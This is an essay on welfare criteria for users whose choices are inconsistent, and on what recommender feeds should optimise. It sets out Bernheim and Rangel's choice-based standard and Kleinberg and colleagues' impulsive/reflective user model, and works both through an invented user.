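# Welfare standards for inconsistent users and the choice of what a recommender should optimise

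## Why clicks and watch time are a doubtful measure of what is good for users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock of posts, videos, songs or products to show a particular person. Social media feeds, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops all use them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that, unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query from the user.

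A user who opens a feed has not asked for anything in particular, so the company that runs it has to decide what counts as a good list. Most companies rank items by how much engagement they expect each to draw, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. The usual defence is that people choose what they prefer, so a feed that predicts their choices well gives them what they want. Welfare economics, which studies when one outcome is better for people than another, has long relied on much the same defence. But people choose differently from the same options depending on the hour, the layout and their mood, a problem welfare economists have studied for some decades. A welfare criterion is a rule for when one outcome is better for a person than another, and it is far from obvious which criterion, if any, a feed that maximises engagement satisfies.

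### How a feed ranks

The notes that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed describe the steps in some detail. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from two places: recent posts by accounts she follows, and posts from the rest of the network that a similarity search matches to her history. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts by accounts she has blocked or muted. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, then takes in her record of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. She might like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger over it or follow its author. She might also mute the author or report the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

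Score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights in a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who keep reappearing, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

Other feeds work similarly. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. It also cites reports from 2021 that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

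The probabilities in the formula are forecasts, which the company can check against what the user does, but it can't check the weights this way. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like and a reply both count 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If a reply counts 10 instead, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B ranks first even though the forecasts haven't changed. A ranking's recommender objective is the quantity it maximises, so whoever sets the weights chooses that objective.

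Real weights can be very uneven. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply that drew a response from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as the first such publication by a major social media platform. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes the new code that X released on January 20, 2026. X left the weights out of that release, which the company said was "for security reasons". Outsiders can therefore see the form of the current objective but not how much weight it gives to each action.

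A company can only partly avoid the choice by letting data set the weights. It can run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of the feed, and keep the weights that do best, but it still has to choose what counts as doing best. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use such tests to find the rankings that keep users coming back, in which case retention is the objective and the weights are a means to it. A company that gives up on engagement still has to choose an objective. Stray and colleagues observe that a rule against promoting falsehoods does not determine which true stories a news recommender should promote, and that anyone who says a feed should not optimise for engagement needs to say what it should optimise for.

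### The case for following behaviour

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) lists three possible reasons to let people's choices guide judgements about their welfare, and these can be used to defend engagement. Choices may be good proxies for well-being. A general policy of deferring to them may tend to improve well-being through better governance, even if people sometimes choose badly. Or choice may deserve respect in its own right. The governance argument is especially strong for feeds, because a company that overrides what hundreds of millions of people do, based on its own theory of what is good for them, holds a power that few of them would knowingly give it.

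There is also a practical argument for relying on behaviour. Edelman (2021) criticises this reliance in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, but concedes that it is hard to displace because behaviour is a simple, universally applicable, robust and high-resolution source of information. It covers every user and every item they scroll past, while a survey covers only some users and some items.

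The defence is exactly right for a user who has no impulsive side, the case with which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start their analysis in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. She opens the app only if she expects its content to be worth more to her than anything else she could be doing, and she leaves once she has had enough. If her sessions grow longer, the feed must be holding her interest for longer, and she is better off, so maximising session length is a sensible way to maximise her welfare.

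A defender of engagement metrics needs to claim only that behaviour is on the whole the best available evidence of what users want, and that satisfying their wants is on the whole good for them, even if some clicks make nobody happier. This defence assumes that engagement reflects choice, that choice reflects preference, and that satisfying preferences amounts to welfare. In *Anti-preferences*, Kreitner concentrates on the second and third of these steps, and argues that where either cannot be made, preference satisfaction is a framework to treat with extreme caution, if not abandon. For a feed, the first step is also open to doubt.

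### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

Revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, is the inference that a person prefers what she chooses to what she could have chosen instead. If she takes an apple when she could have taken a pear, we infer that she prefers the apple.

One such observation is of little use unless her choices are consistent. Economists define consistency by the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest version, for someone who picks exactly one option each time, the axiom requires that if she ever chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. When the axiom holds, as Bernheim puts it, saying that x is revealed preferred to y is equivalent to observing that she picks x from the pair {x, y}. An analyst can infer her ranking from her choices without a theory of her mental processes. If her choices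 from every pair and every trio of options obey the axiom, they all follow from a single fixed ranking of the options.

A choice reversal violates the axiom. It occurs when a person chooses x over y in one situation and y over x in another, with both available each time. If utility is a number u that stands for how good each option is for her, the first choice requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x), and no assignment of numbers can satisfy both. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the analyst may know precisely what she will do in each situation and still not know which option is better for her.

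### An example: Ana's feed

The user Ana and her figures are invented. She can watch news analysis (N), comedy clips (C) or a quarrel thread (T), which is a long public argument between strangers. Her ranking of the three depends on when she chooses.

| When Ana chooses | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At midnight | C | T | N |
| At lunch | C | N | T |
| On Sunday, for the week ahead | N | C | T |

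When the feed shows her an item, she spends 12 minutes on it if it is T, 9 if it is C and 4 if it is N. A feed that maximises time spent therefore shows her T, which she doesn't rank first in any of the three situations.

This result arises because the 12 minutes measure how long Ana stays with the quarrel once it is on her screen, not whether she would pick T while C was on offer. Revealed preference requires an alternative that the person turned down, and Ana's alternative to another minute on the thread was to scroll on or close the app. X's scoring system also leaves out the choice between posts, by design. The model cannot compare candidates while scoring them, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. This makes scores stable and easy to store, but it also means that a high score is a prediction about one post on its own, not about what the user would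 select from a menu. Ana's engagement therefore does not reveal a choice of T over C, even before we consider her inconsistencies.

Suppose the company fixes this by predicting what Ana would pick if offered all three, instead of how many minutes she would watch. At midnight and at lunch she picks C over N, but on Sunday she picks N over C. She picks T over N at midnight and N over T at lunch. A system that learns from her logged choices will in effect settle these conflicts by frequency, so if she mostly opens the app late at night, her midnight choices will dominate. Her Sunday choice may hardly appear in the log, since few feeds have a screen for planning the week. It is hard to see why the situation in which she chooses most often should determine what is good for her.

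We can remove the contradiction in Ana's choices by treating comedy at midnight and comedy chosen on a Sunday as different goods, which a clever feed will learn to serve at the proper times. But Bernheim shows that once well-being may depend on the situation as well as the item, a choice reveals only that the chosen item was best within that situation. It does not reveal whether she is better off in one situation than in another. A redesigned feed changes her situation, so her choices cannot show whether the redesign has helped her. Separating the goods this way also ignores the fact that her Sunday choice was about the week ahead, including midnights.

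Better forecasts do not solve this problem. Even if a model predicted with certainty that Ana will choose C at midnight and N on Sunday, the company would still not know which choice is better for her. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue more generally, in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, that gains in predictive accuracy do not translate directly into better social outcomes.

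### Evidence from real users

An audit by Milli and colleagues gives some idea of how large the gap between engagement and preference is in practice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet users rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, and they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed.

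Both differences are small, and the positive one gives the defence some support, since users' own answers slightly favoured the engagement-based ranking over the chronological one on average. The participants were paid online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large, and they answered about single tweets at a single time. A disagreement between behaviour and survey answers also does not show which is mistaken. But it does mean a company cannot cite time on the platform as proof that users value what they are getting, especially when the content is political.

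Advertising pays companies to hold attention whether or not the user benefits, but Kleinberg and colleagues think engagement can mislead a platform even without that incentive. In their model, the platform cares only about the user's welfare and still goes wrong, because it assumes that she wants what she consumes. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which by counting the chips eaten. Kleinberg and colleagues also stress that some content is more like salad, where refilling the bowl is fine, so engagement is not always a bad guide.

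Recommenders fill gaps in one user's record with the behaviour of similar users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which deals with suggestions of places to go, objects that two people who visit the same places may weigh the burden of the journey against the pleasure of arriving quite differently. It adds that a system that ranks on behaviour takes over the biases in that behaviour and may amplify them as its suggestions influence what people do next. It proposes that the system should sometimes abstain, or fall back on safer suggestions, when a recommendation could well leave the user worse off.

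### A missing theory of welfare

The philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make the most sweeping criticism of the usual defence in *Like It or Not*. As they describe it, the standard story in the research literature is that a recommender estimates users' preferences and then finds good items for them. They point out that this is already a moral justification, because it judges the system by its consequences for users' welfare and measures welfare by the satisfaction of preferences. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that most of it alludes to economic theories that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted. It is therefore doubtful whether the signals recommenders use carry information about the preferences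 that matter for welfare.

The criticism applies to most of the field, but there are exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they count the preferences of the user's patient, long-run self rather than her impulsive one, which is a theory even if one disagrees with it. The criticism also does not require anyone to give up on preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) argues that welfare consists in getting what one would want if properly informed. If Fumagalli is right, the inference from preference to welfare is sound for informed preferences. This does little to justify a feed that maximises minutes, because there is no particular reason to think that Ana's 12 minutes with a quarrel express an informed preference. In any case, Khosrowi and Beck seem to need only the weaker claim that somebody has to say which preferences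 count and why the data bear on them.

### Four kinds of answer

Economists and philosophers have proposed roughly four kinds of standard for judging outcomes for a person whose choices conflict. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep choice as the standard, but treat one option as better than another only if, in every situation that counts, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Model-based approaches attribute the conflict to error, impulse or limited attention, and try to infer the person's underlying preferences. The economist Robert Sugden criticises the appeal to such hidden preferences, and judges a person's position by her opportunity set, the options she can bring about if she chooses, regardless of what she does with them. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) examines his criticism at length. Other anti-paternalist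 proposals, which also refuse to overrule people about their own good, rely on the user's own judgement of how her life is going or on respect for the way she makes up her mind.

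## Bernheim and Rangel: count only what a user chooses under every condition

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) don't require a person's choices to be consistent, but they rank two options only where the person's choices between them never conflict. Ana picks comedy over news at midnight and news over comedy on Sunday, so they would leave the two unranked rather than decide which choice reflects her real preference.

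### Why choice and not hidden preference

Economists can interpret revealed preference in two ways. Some treat Ana's choices as evidence of objectives she has independently of those choices, and define her welfare as achieving those objectives. Bernheim and Rangel define what is better for her by the choices themselves. The difference hardly matters for a consistent person, but it matters a great deal for Ana, because anyone who wants to know her real objectives has to explain why she does not always act on them.

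Bernheim thinks too many such explanations fit the same choices. Suppose Ana keeps planning quiet evenings but scrolls when the evening comes. Perhaps she is patient, and an irrational pull towards the present distorts what she does in the moment. Or perhaps she is impatient, and an irrational anxiety about the future distorts her plans. Economists can build models of both explanations that predict exactly the same choices, so choice data cannot show which is right. Yet a feed should serve her plans if she is patient and her impulses if she is impatient. Bernheim doubts brain scans would help, because they may show which motives are active without showing which is a preference and which is a distortion.

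There may also be no hidden preferences to find. Someone who picks posts by running down a checklist (is it from a friend, is it short, is it funny) can satisfy the weak axiom without having any underlying objective. In a later restatement of the framework, Bernheim finds it more plausible that people form an overall judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weight they give to each part of their experience depends on what the circumstances make salient. If he is right, Ana's midnight and Sunday choices may both be honest judgements, with no truer ranking behind them.

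If choice does not reveal a preference, a welfare standard based on choice needs some other justification. Some justifications are instrumental, meaning that choice matters because it tends to lead to well-being. Two of these came up earlier, namely that choice is a decent proxy for well-being and that deference makes for better governance. Bernheim adds a version that applies only to unambiguous choice. If someone consistently takes A over B, and nobody can get her to take B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, it is fairly safe to infer that she is better off with A. He concedes that this inference rests largely on introspection, because nobody can observe her well-being directly.

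The non-instrumental justification does not depend on well-being. Libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick regard self-determination as a right, and Nozick used it to argue for a minimal state. Bernheim draws the milder conclusion that policymakers should judge an intervention by what the people affected would have chosen for themselves. The argument seems to apply to a feed company too, since it selects things on its users' behalf even though it is not a government.

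I find the instrumental argument much stronger for unambiguous choices than for clicks in general.

 

A single midnight click is weak evidence of what is good for Ana, since a mood or a layout could have produced it. A choice she makes at midnight, at lunch and on Sunday is stronger evidence because it doesn't change with her circumstances, but it can still be a bad choice. If a user picks the quarrel thread every time and regrets it every time, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion still counts the thread as better for her, because she never chooses otherwise. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, separate the complaint that people judge badly from the complaint that irrelevant features of the situation sway their choices. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion by itself addresses only the second complaint.

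### Options and conditions

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalised choice situation, written (X, d). X is the constraint set, the options open to the person given the information she has. The ancillary condition d is a feature of the situation that may change her choice but that an outside evaluator does not treat as part of what she chooses. Their examples include when she chooses, how the options are presented, whether one is labelled the "status quo", and whether she saw an arbitrary number beforehand. When Ana chooses among all three items late at night, X is {N, C, T} and d is "midnight".

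Separating X from d is not logically necessary, but if the analyst writes every circumstance into the options, each choice is a guide only to its own situation. Treating midnight comedy and Sunday comedy as different goods causes the same problem. The analyst therefore has to leave some circumstances out of the description of the options, and needs a principled way to decide which.

Bernheim and Rangel propose asking whether a feature of the choice would change if someone else made the decision. Suppose a planner must give a person either a red car or a green car. The planner can ask which she would choose, because a red car is red whoever chooses it. Now suppose the options are "comedy chosen by Ana at midnight" and "news chosen by Ana at midnight". If the company chooses for her, these options disappear, and "comedy chosen by the company at midnight" takes their place. Ana has never chosen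 or turned down that option, so the company can't use her record as a guide. To learn from her choices, the company must leave the time of choosing out of the options and treat it as ancillary. The test suits recommenders rather well, since their job is to select things for other people.

Bernheim and Rangel also distinguish the conditions under which a person chooses from those under which she experiences what she chose. A person's hunger when she orders a meal is an ancillary condition, but her hunger when she eats it is part of the description of the meal. Similarly, the hour at which Ana picks a clip is an ancillary condition, while the hour at which she watches it may be part of the option.

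An ancillary condition has to be outside the user's control. If Ana can switch to a calmer layout before she picks a post, the layout is not the condition, and the correct d is the whole two-step procedure of picking a layout and then a post. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may differ on what counts as an ancillary condition. Their method works whichever definition analysts use, and if two analysts reach different verdicts because their definitions differ, they can see why they disagree.

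### Unambiguous choice and Ana's three items

Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in any situation that counts and where x is also available. She does not always have to choose x, because she may choose a third option. The definition covers menus of every size and gives no weight to how often a situation occurs.

The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations that count. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to prune it by removing some situations, but the results are easiest to see if every choice counts. Ana's rankings then give the following comparisons.

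| Pair | Midnight | Lunch | Sunday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and T | C | C | C | C P* T |
| N and T | T | N | N | No ranking |
| N and C | C | C | N | No ranking |

Only C P* T holds. An option is a weak welfare optimum if Ana unambiguously chooses nothing else in the set over it, so N and C are both optimal and T is not. The criterion therefore gives a definite objection to a feed that maximises time spent, which picks T for her when comedy would have been better. It does not settle whether the company should show comedy or news. News remains optimal even though Ana passes it over at midnight and at lunch, because choosing it once, on Sunday, is enough.

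T still drops out, and C and N remain, even if we treat the quarrel watched at midnight and the quarrel watched at lunch as different options because they are different experiences. For midnight viewing, we compare what Ana picks at midnight with what she planned on Sunday. C beats T both times, while her choices between N and C still conflict. For lunchtime viewing, C and N both beat T.

A single choice can also overturn the verdict. If Ana picks T over C on one bad evening, and that evening counts, C P* T no longer holds and all three items are optimal. Adding situations to the domain can remove rankings but never create them, so a company that observes Ana under more conditions may be able to conclude less. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if a theory covered every conceivable situation, inconsistencies might make choice essentially useless as a guide, which is one reason they allow pruning.

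### What the criterion guarantees

P* never produces a cycle in which a ranks above b, b above c and c above a. A welfare criterion that allowed such cycles would be of little use, because a planner could make one "improvement" after another and end up back at the start. If a P* b, b P* c and c P* a all held, a person offered all three options could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But she has to choose something (taking nothing can be one of the options), so the cycle is impossible. The same argument rules out cycles of any length.

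P* need not be transitive, however. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from all three. Here a P* b and b P* c, but a and c are unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Without the choice from all three, P* would rank a above b, b above c, and c above a, so every option would look improvable. A company that only asked users to compare two posts at a time could run into this problem.

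Anything a person chooses from a set, in a situation that counts, is a weak welfare optimum in that set. If she chose y while x was available, x P* y is false, and this holds for every x in the set. So no intervention can improve on a choice that counts by moving her to something else she could have had.

An option can also be optimal without being chosen from that set. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with an example based loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. Someone takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for him, because he chose it when there were thirty flavours, but strawberry may also be best, because he picks it over each alternative when the decision is less overwhelming, so P* does not rule out either. By the same reasoning, a user who closes the app when faced with an endless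 list has not shown that every post on it was worse for her than leaving.

Many relations could be defined from the same choices, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* makes as many comparisons as any relation can without overruling choice. This matters because a relation that ranked nothing above anything would also never overrule a choice, but it would be useless. If another relation ranks x above y where P* does not, then in some situation that counts, the person chose y although x was available, and that relation treats the choice as improvable. So a designer who claims that news is better for Ana than comedy is overruling what she does at midnight and at lunch. He may be right, but he needs an argument other than respect for her choices.

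Bernheim and Rangel also show that P* approaches standard welfare analysis as inconsistencies shrink. As a person's choices come closer to maximising some fixed utility function, the set of options that P* places above x approaches the set of options with higher utility than x. Economists had long assumed that they could safely ignore small anomalies, but they had no criterion for inconsistent people against which to check the standard answer.

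"Small" here means that choices come close to the utility-maximising option in every situation that counts, so a large reversal one night in a thousand is not small. Ana could be consistent in 99.9% of her sessions and still lose the ranking of C over T.

### Agreement between selves

The table of Ana's choices can be read as a vote among three people, Midnight Ana, Lunch Ana and Sunday Ana, in which x beats y only if they are unanimous. Economists call this rule the multi-self Pareto criterion. Bernheim and Rangel prove that it coincides with P* if every set of options can occur under every condition and the person's choices under each condition maximise a utility function.

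Ana's example satisfies both assumptions by construction. The pattern that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec call coherent arbitrariness also satisfies them. In this pattern, an arbitrary number changes how much people will pay, but their choices are consistent for any given number. In such cases an analyst can use the unanimity rule without claiming that one person is really several decision-makers.

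The equivalence fails if choices are inconsistent even within one condition. It also fails for decisions that people make in stages, because not every condition can be paired with every set of options. For example, Ana can no longer choose on Tuesday what to watch on Monday. This second failure matters because most critics of feeds have in mind the conflict between tonight's impulse and next week's plan.

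### Present bias over three days

Economists often describe that conflict with a model called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularised. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the value to Ana of what she does on each of three days. On day one she maximises

U₁ = u₁ + β(δu₂ + δ²u₃)

The number δ measures ordinary patience. The number β, which is below 1, reduces the value of everything that does not happen today. When day two arrives, β no longer reduces the value of what happens that day, so she may abandon a plan she made on day one. In the model, she foresees this.

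An option is now a whole path through the three days. The ancillary condition is the decision tree, meaning the order in which she settles each part of the path and the points at which she can commit herself. If every conceivable tree counts, stopping beats scrolling only if no tree exists in which Ana ends up scrolling although she could have stopped. Checking all the trees one by one would be hopeless, but Bernheim and Rangel found a formula that replaces the search. Define

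W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃

so that W applies β afresh for each further day of delay, while U₁ applies it only once. Their theorem is that path c′ P* c″ holds exactly when W(c′) exceeds U₁(c″).

This example uses invented values, with β = 0.7 and δ close enough to 1 to ignore. It covers a night of scrolling followed by two tired days, and two versions of stopping early.

| Path | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | U₁ | W |
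|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9.4 | 9.19 |
| Stopping | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10.4 | 9.14 |
| Stopping, with a larger benefit | 2 | 7 | 7 | 11.8 | 10.33 |

Even on day one, with the temptation in front of her, Ana would rather stop than scroll if those were the only two paths, since 10.4 exceeds 9.4. But P* ranks neither path above the other. It does not rank stopping higher because W for stopping is 9.14, which is less than 9.4, and it does not rank scrolling higher because 9.19 is less than 10.4.

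She could end up scrolling if the choice comes in stages. On day one she can commit herself to the scrolling path, or have a quiet evening and leave the rest open. If she leaves it open, on day two she can either carry on with the plan or go on a binge worth 10.3 that day and nothing the day after. The plan is then worth 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2 to her, so she would binge. She foresees this on day one. A quiet evening followed by a binge is worth 2 + 0.7 × 10.3 = 9.21, which is less than the 9.4 from scrolling, so she commits to scrolling. Stopping was available all along, but she turned it down because she did not trust herself to go through with it.

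With the larger benefit, this can't happen. A temptation would have to be worth at least 7 + 0.7 × 7 = 11.9 to her on day two to lure her away from the plan. On day one, she therefore values a quiet evening followed by that temptation at 2 + 0.7 × 11.9 = 10.33 or more, which is better than scrolling. So she stops scrolling even if she expects to give in on day two.

W can never exceed U₁ for the same path, so whenever P* ranks one path above another, Ana on day one agrees. The converse fails. A path worth 1.9, 5.9 and 5.9 is worse than the original stopping path on every day, yet its U₁ is 10.16, which exceeds 9.14, so P* does not rank stopping above it. Bernheim accepts this result and replies that anyone uncomfortable with it is implicitly judging that some staged choices should not count, and should make that judgement openly by pruning those choices.

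The unpruned criterion becomes less informative as delays lengthen. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a benefit thirty days away keeps 95% of its value in U₁ but only about 21% in W. Bernheim and Rangel expect the criterion to be informative about short-term procrastination but perhaps not about saving for retirement. For feeds, it might therefore help in assessing a night's lost sleep but help very little in assessing the effects of years of scrolling.

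### Measuring a change in money

Economists often measure the effect of a change by compensating variation, the payment that would just make up for it. When a person's choices conflict, there may be no single such payment, so Bernheim and Rangel use two, CV-A and CV-B. Given a choice between the old situation and the new one with a payment, the person unambiguously chooses the new one if the payment is above CV-A and the old one if it is below CV-B. CV-A is never smaller than CV-B, and the two converge as the inconsistencies disappear.

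In his restatement, Bernheim gives the example of someone who will accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the decision is framed. Suppose the object is access to a chronological tab, which an app removes. Compensation above $5 (CV-A) leaves the user better off than before, and compensation below $3 (CV-B) leaves them worse off. At $4, the standard doesn't determine which is the case. If the tab costs less than $3 or more than $5 per user to maintain, a company can still use these figures to decide whether it is worth keeping.

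Suppose the company changes only an ancillary condition, and Ana picks x under the old condition and y under the new one. Both options were available each time, so P* ranks neither above the other. Zero compensation therefore always lies between CV-B and CV-A, which means that the welfare effect of changing only the ancillary condition is always ambiguous.

A company usually sets one objective for all its users, which weakens the criterion further. Bernheim and Rangel call an outcome a weak generalised Pareto optimum if there is no feasible alternative that everyone unambiguously chooses over it. They prove that competitive markets reach such an optimum however inconsistent consumers are, as long as every choice counts and firms maximise profits. This result is a weak defence of existing feeds, because one user with conflicting choices can be enough for a bad outcome to qualify as an optimum,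 and because the theorem concerns goods that people buy at market prices, whereas many feeds are free to users and funded by advertisers.

### Is ranking presentation, or part of what the user chooses?

Suppose all three of Ana's items fit on one screen, and the company moves the quarrel thread from the top to the bottom. Her options are the same, so the order looks like pure presentation. If she picks T when it is on top, with C also visible, she has chosen T over C, and C P* T fails. If she picks C in either order, the move makes no difference to what she gets. The company cannot show in either case that the new order is an improvement. This holds for any re-ranking, as long as ranking is only presentation and every choice counts. For the same reason, a critic cannot show that a re-ranking has made her worse off.

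A real feed is different, because it draws on a huge stock of posts and Ana sees only a few dozen. Bernheim and Rangel define the constraint set by the information a person has. Ana has no reason to expect a clip four hundred places down, so in that sense it is hardly available to her, and moving it to the top gives her something new to choose. The delegation test gives the same result. If somebody else picks a feed for Ana, she still scrolls past the same quarrel on her way to the same joke, so the order of the posts is part of her experience, like the colour of the car. It therefore seems more accurate to treat a long feed as an object in its own right, and to use "presentation" only for the order of a few items she can take in at once.

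Treating the feed as the object of choice makes improvement possible again, but the company then needs different evidence. Clicks inside feeds A and B do not show that Ana would choose A over B. She would have to choose between the two feeds, knowing roughly what each contains, at midnight, at lunch and on Sunday, with each in turn as the default. If she never picks B, then A P* B, and the company has a reason to switch from B to A that an increase in minutes could not provide.

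She may well reverse herself here too, choosing the calmer feed on Sunday and the livelier one at midnight. Letting her save a permanent setting would not resolve this, at least on Bernheim and Rangel's view, because deciding which of her choices should prevail is another choice made under a particular condition, such as on a Sunday rather than at midnight.

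## Model-based welfare: infer the preferences behind inconsistent behaviour

Ana's company can use Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to conclude that comedy is better for her than the quarrel thread, but not to choose between comedy and news. A model-based standard is meant to settle that choice. The designer models how Ana's behaviour departs from her preferences, estimates the model from her data, and ranks items by the estimated preferences alone.

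Economists call this preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would show if she made no errors of reasoning. Thoma gives an example from choices under risk. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2001) estimated people's utilities with prospect theory, which allows for the extra weight people give to losses and how they distort probabilities. They then treated both tendencies as biases, removed them, and used what remained to work out what each person should choose. Recent models of recommenders treat impulses in a similar way.

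### An impulsive system and a reflective one

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive system 1, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective system 2, which looks ahead. The user sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app at all, taking into account the time system 1 is likely to waste.

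Three parameters describe the content:

- p is its moreishness, the probability that an item appeals to system 1.
- q is its span, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- v is its value, the average benefit of an item to system 2 while system 2 still wants more.

A fourth number, W, stands for what she could gain by doing something else for the length of one item.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be elsewhere. Adding the phases together gives

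Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, she never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

The following values are invented, with v = 3 and W = 1 throughout.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer span | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 18 |
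| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company tests two changes to its feed, one that gives the content a longer span and one that makes it more moreish. Both raise the average session from 5 items to 9, so a company that measures only session length will think them equally good. But the first raises the user's utility from 10 to 18, while the second lowers it to 6.

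If the company keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow to 14 items until system 2 decides the app is no longer worth opening, and then they suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero utility. Here that happens at p = 10/11, with sessions of 15 items. They connect this to users who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the most engaged.

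### When more engagement is good for the user

A company controls p, q and v only indirectly, through features it can observe, such as a video's genre. It can't see how these features determine the parameters. The combinations of p, q and v it can reach form what Kleinberg and colleagues call the content manifold. Whether the company should try to increase engagement depends on the shape of this manifold.

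For example, moreish clips may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6 and raises utility from 10 to 11. Raising p further lowers utility, because the extra time lost to system 1 outweighs the extra enjoyment. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.93, where sessions average almost 19 items and the user gains nothing from them. So removing everything that appeals to system 1 would be a mistake, as would treating every increase in engagement as an improvement.

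Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second can happen even when p is zero. Suppose a short instructional video has q = 0.5 and v = 6, and a padded series on the same subject has q = 0.8 and v = 2.5. The user watches 2 items of the short kind for a utility of 10, or 5 items of the padded series for a utility of 7.5. A company that maximises session length will choose the padded series. The defence of engagement for a user with no impulsive side therefore also has to assume that the items on offer are about equally valuable.

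Engagement is a good objective if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues bound the user's loss in this case. If moreishness p never exceeds 0.1, value v always lies within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed produces sessions of 5 items, maximising engagement reduces the user's utility by at most about 1.3 units out of roughly 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues also apply the model to pages that offer several items at once. If each preview has a 20% chance of catching system 1's attention, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. A longer menu gives system 2 better options but makes it less likely to be in charge. A company that sets menu length by engagement will therefore tend to offer too many options, although they also construct a case in which it offers too few.

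### What session lengths cannot show

To use the model, a company has to estimate p and q separately, and it can't do this from session lengths. If we swap p and q, the whole distribution of session lengths stays the same, including the expected length, because a session's length plus one is the sum of two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p.

Swapping p and q makes a large difference to welfare. With v = 6 and W = 1, sessions are 11 items long whether the content has q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 or q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, but utility is 49 in the first case and 1 in the second. A company could not tell which of the two kinds of content it is serving from session lengths alone, however many it logged.

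A company could survey users to compare the time they want to spend with the time they do spend. This would separate the two cases, because the average user watches 1 item more than she wanted to in the first and 9 more in the second. The company could also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content probably has high value but is also very moreish.

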